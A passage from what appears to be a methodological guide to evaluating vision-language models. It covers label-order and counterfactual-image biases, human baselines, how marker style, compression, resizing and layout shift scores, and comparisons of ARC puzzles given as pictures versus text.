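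The prompt lists the three labels, which can come in six orders. Across all six orders, the model's zero-shot accuracy was 41.0%. Guessing uniformly at random would score 33.3%, but the three answers are not equally common in the 14,740 test items, and always answering "contradiction" would score 38.8%. The model was therefore only 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a strategy that ignores both the photograph and the sentence.

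Changing only the order of the labels changed many answers. The model gave the same answer under all six orders for only 7,106 items, fewer than half. It chose "entailment" 57% of the time when that label came first and 83% of the time in an order that put it last. An evaluator who tried only one order would have missed this.

Pitta and colleagues then limited what the model could see:

| Accuracy in % | "Entailment" listed first | "Entailment" listed last |
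|---|---|---|
| Full photograph | 44.5 | 41.3 |
| Random crop | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Black picture | 36.0 | 36.9 |

The full photographs added only 8.5 and 4.4 points over black pictures. The sensible answer for a black picture is always "neutral", but the model answered "entailment" 84% and 90% of the time. Always answering "entailment" gets 35.4%, which explains the model's score on black pictures. It also made up evidence, describing two people in basketball jerseys when given a black picture and a sentence about two basketball players. By an automatic measure of similarity, its explanations for black pictures were as close to human explanations as those for real photographs, so a plausible explanation does not prove that a model used the picture.

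The crops are harder to interpret. If a crop removes the evidence, "neutral" becomes the right answer, but the answer key still refers to the full photograph. With "entailment" listed first, the share of "neutral" answers rose from 33% to 51% on cropped photographs, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from reasonable "neutral" answers that were marked wrong. A better test would use two crops of the same size, one removing a part that the evaluator knows to be decisive and the other removing something irrelevant. Accuracy should fall to the guessing level with the first crop and hardly change with the second.

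Training on the task raised the model's accuracy to 83.3%. A blind run of the trained model would be needed to find out how much of this came from the photographs and how much from regularities in the sentences.

Swapping parts of the picture avoids the problem of missing evidence. On the puddle sheet, the evaluator swaps the outlines in panels B and C and changes nothing else, so the right answer moves from B to C. A model that compares the outlines should change its answer, while one that is biased towards the letter B will not. Scoring a pair as correct only if both answers are right also lowers the chance of guessing correctly from one in three to one in nine.

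### Pictures that contradict what is usual

Blind controls, which withhold the picture, miss an important shortcut. A model can't answer "How many legs does this animal have?" without the picture, but with it, the model can recognise a puma and recall that pumas have four legs instead of counting them. On an ordinary photograph, this gives the right answer. A counterfactual image, altered so that the usual answer is wrong, shows whether the model recalled the answer or counted.

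Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, built the VLMBias test on this idea. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, and made similar small changes to flags, chess positions and game boards. They also altered optical illusions so that the well-known answer became false. Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. Their average accuracy was 17.05% on the altered pictures overall and 2.12% on animal legs. Of all their answers about the altered pictures, 75.70% matched the usual version.

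The average includes the illusions, which have yes-or-no answers. Guessing would give 50% on them, and the models scored 50.87%. The average over the other six tasks is about 11%. Some items are also difficult regardless of what the viewer expects. For example, the lines on a Go board, normally 19 in each direction, are tedious to count.

Even so, the models clearly tend towards the usual answer. When Vo and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" about the altered pictures, accuracy was 25.11%. After the correction for guessing, this is −0.50, and a clearly negative value means that something is steering the models to the wrong answer. Asking the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised counting accuracy by less than two points, but removing the background, or the familiar surroundings of the counted parts, raised it by 21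 points.

The vision encoder probably did not cause the error. The team's linear probe on LLaVA-OneVision's encoder distinguished four-legged from five-legged animals with 95.26% accuracy, while the model itself output "4" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The caveat about the probe's solved examples in BlindTest also applies here.

Later models have done somewhat better on VLMBias, but unevenly. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, reached 30.72%, largely because it scored 84.72% on chess pieces, but it scored only 4.76% on animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the animals in VLMBias rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and the training method. The gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent. A model may therefore score better on VLMBias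 because it has practiced on extra legs, even if it doesn't check pictures more carefully in general.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner version of the test with newer models. It has 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered to change the number of some part, such as a car with six wheels or a cat with three legs. The numbers are mostly small, and each question offers four to choose from. With reasoning switched off, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, scored highest on the normal pictures (96.9%) but only 47.5% on the altered ones, below the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%).

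In about 77% of their errors, the models gave the usual number, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. They were worse at noticing missing parts than added ones. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were recognising the parrot in the picture. A blind control cannot detect this shortcut, because it removes the picture the models use to recognise the animal.

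A model has no usual answer to recall for an unfamiliar outline, so these low scores do not carry over directly to the puddle sheet. But a model can also form expectations from the picture itself. In the last VLMBias task, Vo and colleagues invented grids in which the number of marks per cell follows a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models were right about that cell 22.44% of the time, and 43.45% of their answers fit the pattern instead. An evaluator who generates regular pictures should therefore include some exceptions.

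### A fair human baseline

A low model score can also mean that the picture is unclear or that the answer key is wrong. The simplest check is to have people answer the same items. Their score depends on the conditions, however, and viewing time alone can change it a great deal. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people normal and altered animals for a fixed time, then let them answer at leisure:

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals | Correct on normal animals |
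|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0% | 98.8% |
| 1 second | 82.9% | 97.9% |
| 2 seconds | 93.8% | 100.0% |

When shown the picture for a fifth of a second, people also gave the usual number in about a third of their answers. Each row covers only 16 to 28 people, but the trend is steep, and even people given the shortest glance scored above the models' 2.12%. These results show that the extra legs are visible, but they don't show the same for the altered car logos, which are a small part of the picture and on which the models scored 0.44%.

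*CounterCount* has a more elaborate human baseline. Alzahrani and colleagues recruited people through a crowdsourcing platform and used ten trial pictures to screen out careless ones. Those who passed saw the same four-option questions as the models, for at most 25 seconds each. Twenty-five people judged every picture, and their majority answer was correct for 98.9% of normal pictures and 97.5% of altered ones.

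Giving people the same wording and options as the models is good practice, but taking a majority vote of their answers makes the comparison unequal, because each model answered only once. If each person were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote of 25 people would be right 98% of the time, so the 97.5% could be well above a typical person's score. The average score of individual people would be a better comparison, and the majority vote could be used to check the answer key.

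The screening also gave people a hint. Six of the ten trial pictures were altered, so everyone who passed knew that odd animals might appear, while the models had no such warning. Telling the models that some images were altered raised their average on altered pictures from 49.5% to 53.8%. People given the same warning scored 97.8%, almost the same as people without it, but the people without it had already seen the altered trial pictures. The gap between people and models is far too large for the hint to explain, but a similar hint could change the result of a closer comparison.

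The choice of human participants depends on the claim being tested. Ordinary adults with normal eyesight are enough for a test on puddles, but a test on X-rays needs radiologists if the claim is about expert performance. Attention checks are reasonable if the evaluator sets the pass mark beforehand and reports how many people failed. People and models should also have similar aids. If a model can enlarge the picture or run code on it, people should at least be able to zoom in and take notes. If the instructions for people include the rule that a rotated copy counts as the same shape, the model's prompt has to include it too.

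The reviewers in the see-or-guess study saw Gemini's proposed answer and marked it right or wrong. This is easier than finding the answer unaided, and seeing the proposed answer may bias them towards agreeing, so this check of the answer key is not a human baseline.

A baseline can also go wrong after the data are in. Evaluators often drop the items that many people missed, on the grounds that they must be faulty. Some are, but others were just unlucky. Suppose every item is equally good and every person has an 80% chance of solving it. Four people try each item, and the evaluator keeps those that at least three of them solved. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8⁴ = 0.41, and the chance that exactly three do is also 0.41. The evaluator therefore keeps 82% of the items, half with four correct answers and half with three. The human score on the kept items is

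$$\frac{0.41 \times 4 + 0.41 \times 3}{0.82 \times 4} = 0.875.$$

In this example, the human score rises from 80% to 87.5%, although the removed items were no worse than the rest. A model's score on the kept items would not change, so the model would appear to fall further behind people. The same mechanism accounts for part of the rise in the human score on Humanity's First Exam.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by selecting items with one group of people and measuring the baseline with another. In the example, the new group would score 80% again. If the cleaning had removed real faults, the new group's score would rise, and the size of the rise would show how much the test had improved. An evaluator who can recruit only one group can inspect the missed items, drop only those with an identifiable fault, such as a wrong answer key or two matching panels, and report the human and model scores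 before and after the removal.

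## Choosing how the picture is marked, sized and compressed

The puddle sheet needs letters so that the model can name a panel. The evaluator has to choose the size and position of the letters, the sheet's size in pixels and file format, and whether to send the four outlines as one picture or as four. Each of these choices can change a model's score, even though none of them changes which outline matches the reference.

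### Visual markers and VPBench

A visual marker is a dot, box, arrow or label that shows which part of a picture a question is about. BLINK, a widely used perception test from 2024, marks some items with dots and others with boxes or arrows. Feng, Lian and colleagues noticed in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) that changing a marker from red to blue could change a model's score. They built VPBench, a test about ten times as large as BLINK, to measure such effects.

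VPBench has two tasks. In relative depth, the model has to identify which of two marked points in a photograph is closer to the camera. In point correspondence, one photograph has a marked reference point and another has several marked candidates, and the model has to pick the candidate on the same part of the object. The default marker is a small red circle with its label above it. The team drew 16 other styles, which change the marker's colour, shape or size, or the label's size, position or wording. It tested nine models, most of them from 2025.

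Using a different marker style changed accuracy by up to 21 percentage points on the same pictures and questions. The table shows some of the point correspondence results, with the default score in percent and the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Default | Blue marker | Smaller label text | Larger label text | Larger marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | −2.1 | +1.9 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
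| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | −4.0 | +0.6 | −4.8 | +1.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | +0.1 | −17.1 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | −0.1 | −6.0 | −2.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8 | −0.9 | −1.0 | −5.1 | −1.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 36.9 | −2.6 | −10.3 | +0.3 | +3.1 |

Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, fell from third place to sixth when the label text was smaller, while both Gemini models did slightly better. No style was best or worst for every model. On relative depth, Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when the markers were red, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first among all the models when they were blue.

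These effects probably have different causes. If the label text is too small for a model to read, a fall in accuracy is weak evidence about its ability to match points. The effect of colour is harder to explain by legibility, since a blue dot is about as visible as a red one. Feng and colleagues suggest that some models have learned to look for red circles in particular.

The team also showed how someone could use marker style to manipulate a ranking. On a selection of BLINK's depth questions, InternVL3-8B, a small open model, came fourth with 76.47%. Square markers lowered it to eighth, with 63.53%. Larger label text raised it to third, with 77.65%, just above Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the scores in this demonstration are multiples of 1/85, which suggests a set of 85 items. If so, the model would have needed only one more correct answer to rise to third, and would have had eleven fewer when it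 fell to eighth.

### Telling marker effects from sampling noise

Feng and colleagues also checked how much a ranking changes when the marker stays the same and only the items differ. They drew 1,000 random sets of 100 items from each VPBench task, and did the same with MME, an older test that depends more on general knowledge. The VPBench rankings changed substantially from set to set. The models' accuracy also varied more than on MME, partly because scores near 50% vary more between samples than scores near 90%.

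To measure the effect of the marker separately, the team used a paired bootstrap. It starts from the model's answers to all $N$ items with the default marker $m_0$ and with another marker $m_j$. A program draws $N$ items at random, putting each back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It computes the accuracy under both markers on this same draw and subtracts:

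$$\Delta_j^{s} = \text{acc}_{m_0}^{s} - \text{acc}_{m_j}^{s},$$

where $s$ numbers the draw. After many draws, the middle 95% of these differences form a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the marker's effect is larger than sampling noise would easily explain.

Pairing helps because a sample with many hard items lowers both scores, so most of that variation cancels out when they are compared. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 items correctly with red markers. With blue markers, it gets 60 of those wrong but gets 30 others right, for a total of 570. The paired interval for the three-point drop runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. Treating the scores as if they came from unrelated sets of items would widen the interval to about −1.3 to 7.3 points, which includes zero, so the drop could be due to chance.

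In VPBench, every model was significantly affected by at least one style, and most styles significantly affected at least one model. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with 16 comparisons per model at the 95% level, one or more would often look significant by chance. But the 17-point drop for Llama 4 Scout is much too large to be due to chance.

Feng and colleagues also divide the variance of $\Delta_j^{s}$ by the variance of the default score, and take a ratio of 1 or more to mean that the marker affects the score at least as much as resampling the items does. But if a share $f$ of the answers flips between right and wrong and the net change is $d$, the variance of the difference is $(f-d^2)/N$. A marker that flips 45 answers in each direction does not change accuracy, yet its ratio is slightly higher than in the red and blue example. The ratio therefore measures how unstable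 the answers are, and the confidence interval is the better guide to whether the score changed.

### File compression

JPEG files save space by discarding fine detail, and a lower quality setting discards more. Feng and colleagues compared their default files with JPEG quality levels of 70, 80 and 90, which people can hardly tell apart. The ranking of the nine models changed considerably on BLINK's depth questions, but only one pair of models swapped places on MME.

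The comparison reports ranks instead of accuracy, which makes small effects look large. In the 85-item ranking above, five models were within two correct answers of each other, so a few changed answers could reorder them. The experiment shows that compression can change a close ranking on a small test, but not that mild compression makes models much less accurate.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) measured accuracy under 49 kinds of picture alteration. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, its nine main models, all open, were fairly robust to JPEG compression. Resampling and warping did much more harm, lowering accuracy by up to 34 points at the strongest settings. Even a mild glass-blur effect, which shifts pixels locally, lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while strong darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Turning the pictures upside down reduced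 accuracy by 10.3 points and inverting the colours by 10.1, although some of these losses may come from questions about position or colour whose right answer changed with the picture.

The evaluator can avoid compression loss in a drawn test sheet by saving it as PNG. Photographs have usually been through JPEG compression already, so the aim is to avoid further loss. Anthropic's *Vision* documentation page warns that repeated compression can hurt performance and recommends inspecting the actual files sent to the model.

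### What happens to a large picture

Companies have different rules for limiting how many image tokens a picture can use. Anthropic shrinks a picture for Claude 4.7 and later models until its long side is at most 2,576 pixels and it needs at most 4,784 tokens, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. For its other models, the limits are 1,568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the default setting keeps a picture at full size unless it is more than 65,535 pixels long or wide, and rejects any picture that needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The "high" setting shrinks pictures to at most 2,500 patches, so it can show the model less detail than the default. For the older GPT-5.4, the default is the same as "high".

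Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, checked such rules against the token counts the services reported, and the counts matched for every test image the services accepted. The table gives their results for a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, along with a calculation of what would happen to a dent 12 pixels wide in one of the puddle outlines. The Gemini figures are estimates because Google does not publish how many pixels a token covers.

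| Model and setting | Size the model receives | Width of the dent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,212 × 1,659 | 6.6 pixels |
| Earlier Claude models | 1,270 × 952 | 3.8 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 pixels wide | about 7 pixels |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | about 1,300 pixels wide | about 4 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000 × 3,000 | 12 pixels |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 1,824 × 1,368 | 5.5 pixels |

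Models sent the same file therefore don't all see the same picture. To find out how much this matters, Vohra and Xu tested how well seven current models could read random five-character codes. Each image showed one code on a plain background, with letters between 4 and 128 pixels tall. On a background 1,024 pixels wide, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could read half the codes when the letters were 4.2 pixels tall. On a background 8,000 pixels wide, the letters had to be 12.0 pixels tall for it to read half. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the required height rose from 4.2 to 13.2 pixels.

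Claude's two size limits made it possible to check directly whether shrinking was the cause. On the largest background, the looser limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side as the stricter one. If shrinking was the cause, the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times as tall under the stricter limit. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5. On a smaller background, both were about 1.55, so the fit is good but not perfect. Shrinking is not the only problem with large pictures, because Qwen3.8-27B needed larger letters on larger backgrounds even when it received the pictures at full size.

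The same study tested models on 601 multiple-choice questions about small objects in large photographs. Sending each photograph as an overview plus four or nine enlarged tiles raised accuracy from 72.4% to 83.5% for Sonnet 5.5 and from 68.1% to 80.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 50.7%, far below the other two models, to 83.7%, slightly above them. This was mainly because its service had rejected 215 of the original photographs, which the study counted as wrong answers.

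Tiling also helped Claude on photographs that its service did not shrink, by 5.3 points for Sonnet and 12.2 for Haiku. A small object fills a larger share of a tile than of the whole photograph, so tiling may make it easier to find as well as preserving its pixels. Tiling therefore changes the task as well as the resolution, because the evaluator does part of the searching for the model.

Claude's replies usually show when a detail has disappeared from the picture, but Gemini's often do not. Vohra and Xu examined questions that a model answered correctly with tiles but incorrectly with the whole photograph. In about half of these cases, Claude and Gemini chose the option saying that the picture did not show enough detail. Claude gave most of its other wrong answers with a stated confidence below 70 out of 100. Counting both kinds of reply as warnings, Claude Haiku gave a warning in 91% of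 its cases and Claude Sonnet in 95%. Gemini gave all of its other wrong answers with high confidence, and these made up 43% to 48% of its cases. An evaluator can therefore treat an unsure reply from Claude as a sign that the picture needs enlarging, but a confident reply from Gemini does not show that the detail survived.

### When more pixels do not help

Extra resolution helps only if the missing detail was causing the errors. In Vo and colleagues' test of altered animals and logos, increasing the picture size from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%. The models' tendency to answer as if the picture were unaltered affected accuracy much more than resolution did.

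On many tests, accuracy barely changes over a range of image sizes, then falls steeply as the image shrinks further. *VisualDeltas* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy stayed between 66.6% and 68.0% as the resolution fell from 100% to 40% of the original, then dropped to 33.4% at the smallest sizes. An evaluator can find this range with a short pilot run and choose a size well inside it.

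Larger pictures can lower accuracy. In *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models* (2025), the best size was between 336 and 560 pixels per side, depending on the task, and 224 and 672 did worse. Those sizes are small by current standards, so the result is more useful as evidence that the best size depends on the task than as a guide to choosing a size today.

A low-detail setting can also make a model reason more. Pola's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs* tested GPT-5.5 for OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. On questions shown as images, low detail lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 65.2%. It also raised the cost per question from 4.5 to 5.1 cents, because the model used 1.6 times as much reasoning on the poorer images.

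### Small changes in size

Some models divide a picture into tiles or a grid that depends on its exact dimensions, so adding one row of pixels can change the whole arrangement. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared one-pixel changes in size that switched the arrangement with nearby one-pixel changes that did not. Across seven open models, answers changed between right and wrong 5.59 percentage points more often when the arrangement switched. Changing only the arrangement had a similar effect, so the extra row of pixels was not the main cause.

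Lin and colleagues then examined 300 errors caused by such switches. In 59.3% of them, the model could still read the necessary text correctly when the prompt specified exactly what to read. As with the two circles in BlindTest, the language model had access to much of the information but failed to use it to answer the original question.

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, made larger changes that added no information, either enlarging each picture or placing it on a bigger white background. Pixtral 12B, an open model from 2024, kept 89% of its originally correct answers when the pictures were enlarged, but only 52% when white space turned them into long strips. Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, kept 68% with enlarged pictures and 84% with strips, so each change favours a different model. Long strips are worth avoiding, since most models did worse with them than with white space added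 in both directions. Four puddle panels in a row can easily produce such a strip.

Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors reflect a basic inability to reason. Llama 3.2 11B, a 2024 model, originally got about half of the questions wrong, but it got only 11.4% wrong in every version of the picture. The 11.4% figure overstates what the model can do, because ten independent guesses on a four-choice question include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. The result is still good evidence that the model's answers are unstable.

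### One picture or several

For the puddle sheet, the evaluator also has to choose between one picture with all four outlines and four separate pictures. Published results point in different directions:

| Test | Result with everything in one picture | Possible complication |
|---|---|---|
| *VOILA* | GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL, both from 2024, did about 40% worse | The combined picture may have lost resolution |
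| *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning* | Most models did better, by 42.3% on average relative to their scores with separate pictures | The single picture also contained the question's text |
| *RealBench* | Closed models generally did worse, open models built for several pictures tended to do better | The two groups also differ in their training and image processing |

*VOILA* (2025) uses visual analogies, and *RealBench* (2025) tests multi-image understanding in Chinese. A few weak models may inflate the average in the mathematics test, *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (2025). One of them, Emu2-Chat, improved by 281.5%, compared with 21.3% for Qwen-VL-Max. LLaVA-Interleave-7B, which is designed for several pictures, did 17.6% worse with a single one.

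Resolution can explain part of the disagreement, because panels in one picture share its token limit. If each puddle panel is 1,500 by 1,500 pixels, four separate panels keep their full size under Anthropic's rule for recent models. A combined sheet of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels shrinks to 1,932 by 1,932, so each panel is only 966 by 966. A fair comparison of the two layouts should use panels of that smaller size in both.

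Even at equal resolution, the vision encoder can combine information from different panels in a single picture, whereas separate pictures can leave the comparison to the language model, as Zhang found with Qwen3-VL-8B. Separate pictures don't need labels drawn on them, because the prompt can name each one in text. These layout results come from 2025 or earlier, so testing both layouts on current models is safer than assuming one is better.

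### Tuning the presentation to each model

Giving every model the same presentation can seem unfair when models respond so differently. A red marker may happen to suit one model, and another model's service may reject a large file. One could therefore argue that each model should get the marker, size and layout that work best for it, just as people may wear their own glasses for an eye test.

This argument is good when the evaluator wants to know what a model can do in a carefully prepared system. Giving every model the same file can mislead, as in Vohra and Xu's results, where GPT-6.1 Sol scored low mostly because of the size limit. It is reasonable to fix such technical obstacles for every model before comparing them.

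When an evaluator tries several presentations and picks the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. Suppose 16 marker styles suit a model equally well, and random error moves each score independently with a standard deviation of two points. The best of the 16 scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. This gives a model whose evaluator tries 16 styles an advantage over one whose evaluator tries two.

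Evaluators can remove this bias by choosing the presentation on one set of items and measuring the score on another, with the same number of trials for each model. The tuned score still applies only when items with known answers are available for choosing the best style, and someone who shows a model an unfamiliar picture for the first time usually has none. Evaluators testing new judgments should therefore report the score under a fixed presentation first, with the tuned score beside it as an estimate of how much preparation can add.

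### A procedure for the puddle sheet

1. **Keep the parts separate.** The evaluator stores the clean outlines and the coordinates of the labels instead of only finished sheets. Feng and colleagues recommend releasing tests in this form, so that others can redraw the markers.

2. **Choose a size that every service accepts.** A sheet of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels passes through recent Claude models and GPT-6 Astra without shrinking, provided the latter is not set to low detail. By Vohra and Xu's estimates, Gemini 3.8 Flash also keeps it whole at the default setting. The sheet should use 3,364 image tokens on Claude and 3,000 on GPT-6 Astra, so a different count is a sign that something has changed it.

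3. **Fix a default and a few alternatives before the main run.** The default might be one PNG sheet with black letters above the panels. Reasonable alternatives are blue letters, larger letters, a slightly different sheet size and four separate pictures. A pilot on other items can show whether the letters are readable and the outlines large enough.

4. **Run every model on the same items under every setting.** The paired bootstrap can then test whether a setting changed a model's accuracy. Changing one thing at a time makes the cause easier to identify, although a few combined changes are useful because two harmless changes may cause trouble together.

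5. **Report the settings and the spread.** The report should give the marker style, picture size, file format, layout and detail setting, along with the default score, the mean, and the lowest and highest scores. Suppose model A scores 74%, 71%, 69% and 75% under four settings, and model B scores 72%, 73%, 70% and 68%. Model A has the higher mean, but each model wins under two settings. The evaluator should report ranges of 69% to 75% and 68% to 73%, without declaring a winner.

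## Giving the same puzzle as a picture or as text

Besides changing a picture's marker or file size, an evaluator can replace the picture with the same puzzle written in symbols. The rule and the right answer are the same in both versions, so a difference in score points to how the model reads the puzzle.

This comparison needs puzzles that convert exactly between picture and text. Grids of coloured cells work well because a program can replace each colour with a digit, such as 0 for black and 1 for blue, and the rows of digits then contain everything the picture shows. The puddle sheet is a much poorer candidate, since each outline would become a long list of coordinates.

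### ConceptARC in digits and in colours

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, has 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

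In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 items to three models from 2025. In the text version, the grids were written as digits. In the picture version, one picture showed the examples and another showed the test grid. The models answered both versions in the same form, with a rule in words and an output grid in digits. They had one try at each item, and an answer counted as correct only if every cell was right. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code.

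| Accuracy in % | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3 | 6.7 |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1 | 5.6 |
| o3, medium effort, with Python | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort | 60.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, medium effort, with Python | 55.0 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort | 66.0 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, medium effort, with Python | 60.4 | 5.8 |
| People | – | 73.0 |

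At medium effort, o3 scored 71.5 points lower when the digits were replaced with colours. Strict marking does not explain the drop, because no picture score changed when the team also accepted correct grids in the wrong format. Claude's text score without Python did rise, from 60.2% to 72.5%.

The human score comes from an earlier study in which people saw pictures and drew their answers in a grid editor, so it belongs with the picture column. o3 scored 77.1% on the text version, slightly better than people, but nobody in the human study saw that version. In the picture version, the models also had to translate colours into digits, which people did not have to do.

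Python made little difference to o3's text score but raised its picture score by 23.6 points. The models often used it to recover the grid from the pixels. This suggests that reading the grid was a large part of the difficulty.

### Right answers with the wrong rule

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each input grid contains several coloured objects, and the output is the same grid without the top and bottom objects. The three models gave three different rules when the puzzle was written in digits and they ran at medium effort. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between. Beger and colleagues call this a correct-intended rule because it fits the examples and uses the concept the designers had in mind.

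Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for each colour, and remove the first two. This also fits every example, so it is a correct-unintended rule, but it gave the wrong output for the test grid. The tie-break depends on the text version, which codes red as 2 and green as 3, because the colours have no such numerical order in the picture. The rule from o3 was to remove every shape of the smallest size. It does not fit all the examples, so it is incorrect.

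An unintended rule can also produce the right output. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the values that occur least often, which happened to be the right colour.

The team classified the rules by hand. The next table compares how often each model produced the right grid with how often it stated the intended rule, at medium effort with Python. The rule figures for text are calculated from the team's published percentages.

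| % of the 480 items | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Picture: right grid | Picture: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 57.3 | 29.2 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 6.9 | 14.4 |

When the puzzles were given as text, o3 produced the right grid for about three quarters of the items but stated the intended rule for fewer than three fifths. Judging by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate how well o3 grasped the concepts. The same is true of Gemini, but not of Claude. Claude gave a wrong grid with the intended rule slightly more often than it gave a right grid with another rule, so the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out.

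People relied on unintended rules less often than o3 did. Of the correct answers with a classifiable rule, 91% of people's and 73% of o3's had the intended rule. The table leaves people out because the earlier study did not collect their rules for wrong answers.

With pictures, accuracy instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated the rule more often than they produced the right grid, and Gemini stated it four times as often as it got the grid right. Beger and colleagues found visual errors in 49% of o3's picture answers and 77% of Gemini's. Typical errors were a wrong grid size, an object slightly out of place, or the wrong digit for a colour. A model can detect that the top and bottom objects disappear without locating the exact cells they occupy, but it needs those cells to write the output.

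Pictures made it harder for the models to find the rule, as well as to write the answer. The share of items for which o3 stated the intended rule was 17 percentage points lower with pictures than with text, and Claude's share was 43 points lower.

A stated rule is also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. The output grid matched the rule in more than 90% of cases, but this only shows that two parts of the same answer agree. Each model also tried 48 text items three times, and its rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% to 56% of the items, although the overall percentages were stable.

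Another weakness of the text scores is that ARC puzzles in text are usually written with digits, so models may have trained on many puzzles in this form. In a small follow-up, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". On the public ARC puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The logic of the puzzles was unchanged, so familiarity with the digits probably helped. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to process for other reasons, such as how the text is split into tokens.

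### Finding the rule in a picture and applying it in text

If reading exact cells is the main problem, pictures might still help a model find the rule. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting each puzzle into two steps. The model first stated a rule from the examples, then received that rule and applied it to the test grid. Either step could use text or pictures. The table shows accuracy on 400 ARC puzzles. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so its results are of historical interest.

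| Accuracy in % | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from pictures, applied in text | Rule from pictures, applied in pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Rules found in pictures worked slightly better than rules found in text. The gain was 12 to 14 puzzles out of 400, which could be luck for any one model, but it was similar for all three. Applying the rule in pictures lowered scores by much more, up to 20.5 points for o4-mini. The rule was the same in the second and third columns, so the drop must have come from applying it. The team found that models looking at a large grid often confused a cell with its neighbours.

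This seems to conflict with the ConceptARC results, where models found the intended rule less often in pictures, but the two studies measured different things. In the two-step test, the model that applied the rule in text also received the examples as digits, so it could correct a vague or slightly wrong rule. In the ConceptARC picture runs, the model never saw the digits. Pictures may therefore be good enough for a model to propose a rule even when they are not good enough for it to check one.

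Zhang, Zang and colleagues then used both formats together. The model found the rule in pictures and applied it in text. A program drew the resulting grid, and the model judged from the drawing whether the grid fitted the examples. If the model judged that it didn't, it tried again in text, up to three times. Accuracy rose from 35.0% with text alone to 42.25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 42.25% to 46.75% for o4-mini. Qwen3-VL-235B gained only two percentage points.

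Extra attempts alone could have produced some of this gain, so the team also ran the checking step entirely in text. After three rounds, GPT-4o had gained 0.5 points with text checks and 3.75 with picture checks. Gemini had gained 0.75 and 1.5 points, a difference of three puzzles, so half of its improvement cannot be credited to the use of pictures.

### Doodles as pictures and as coordinates

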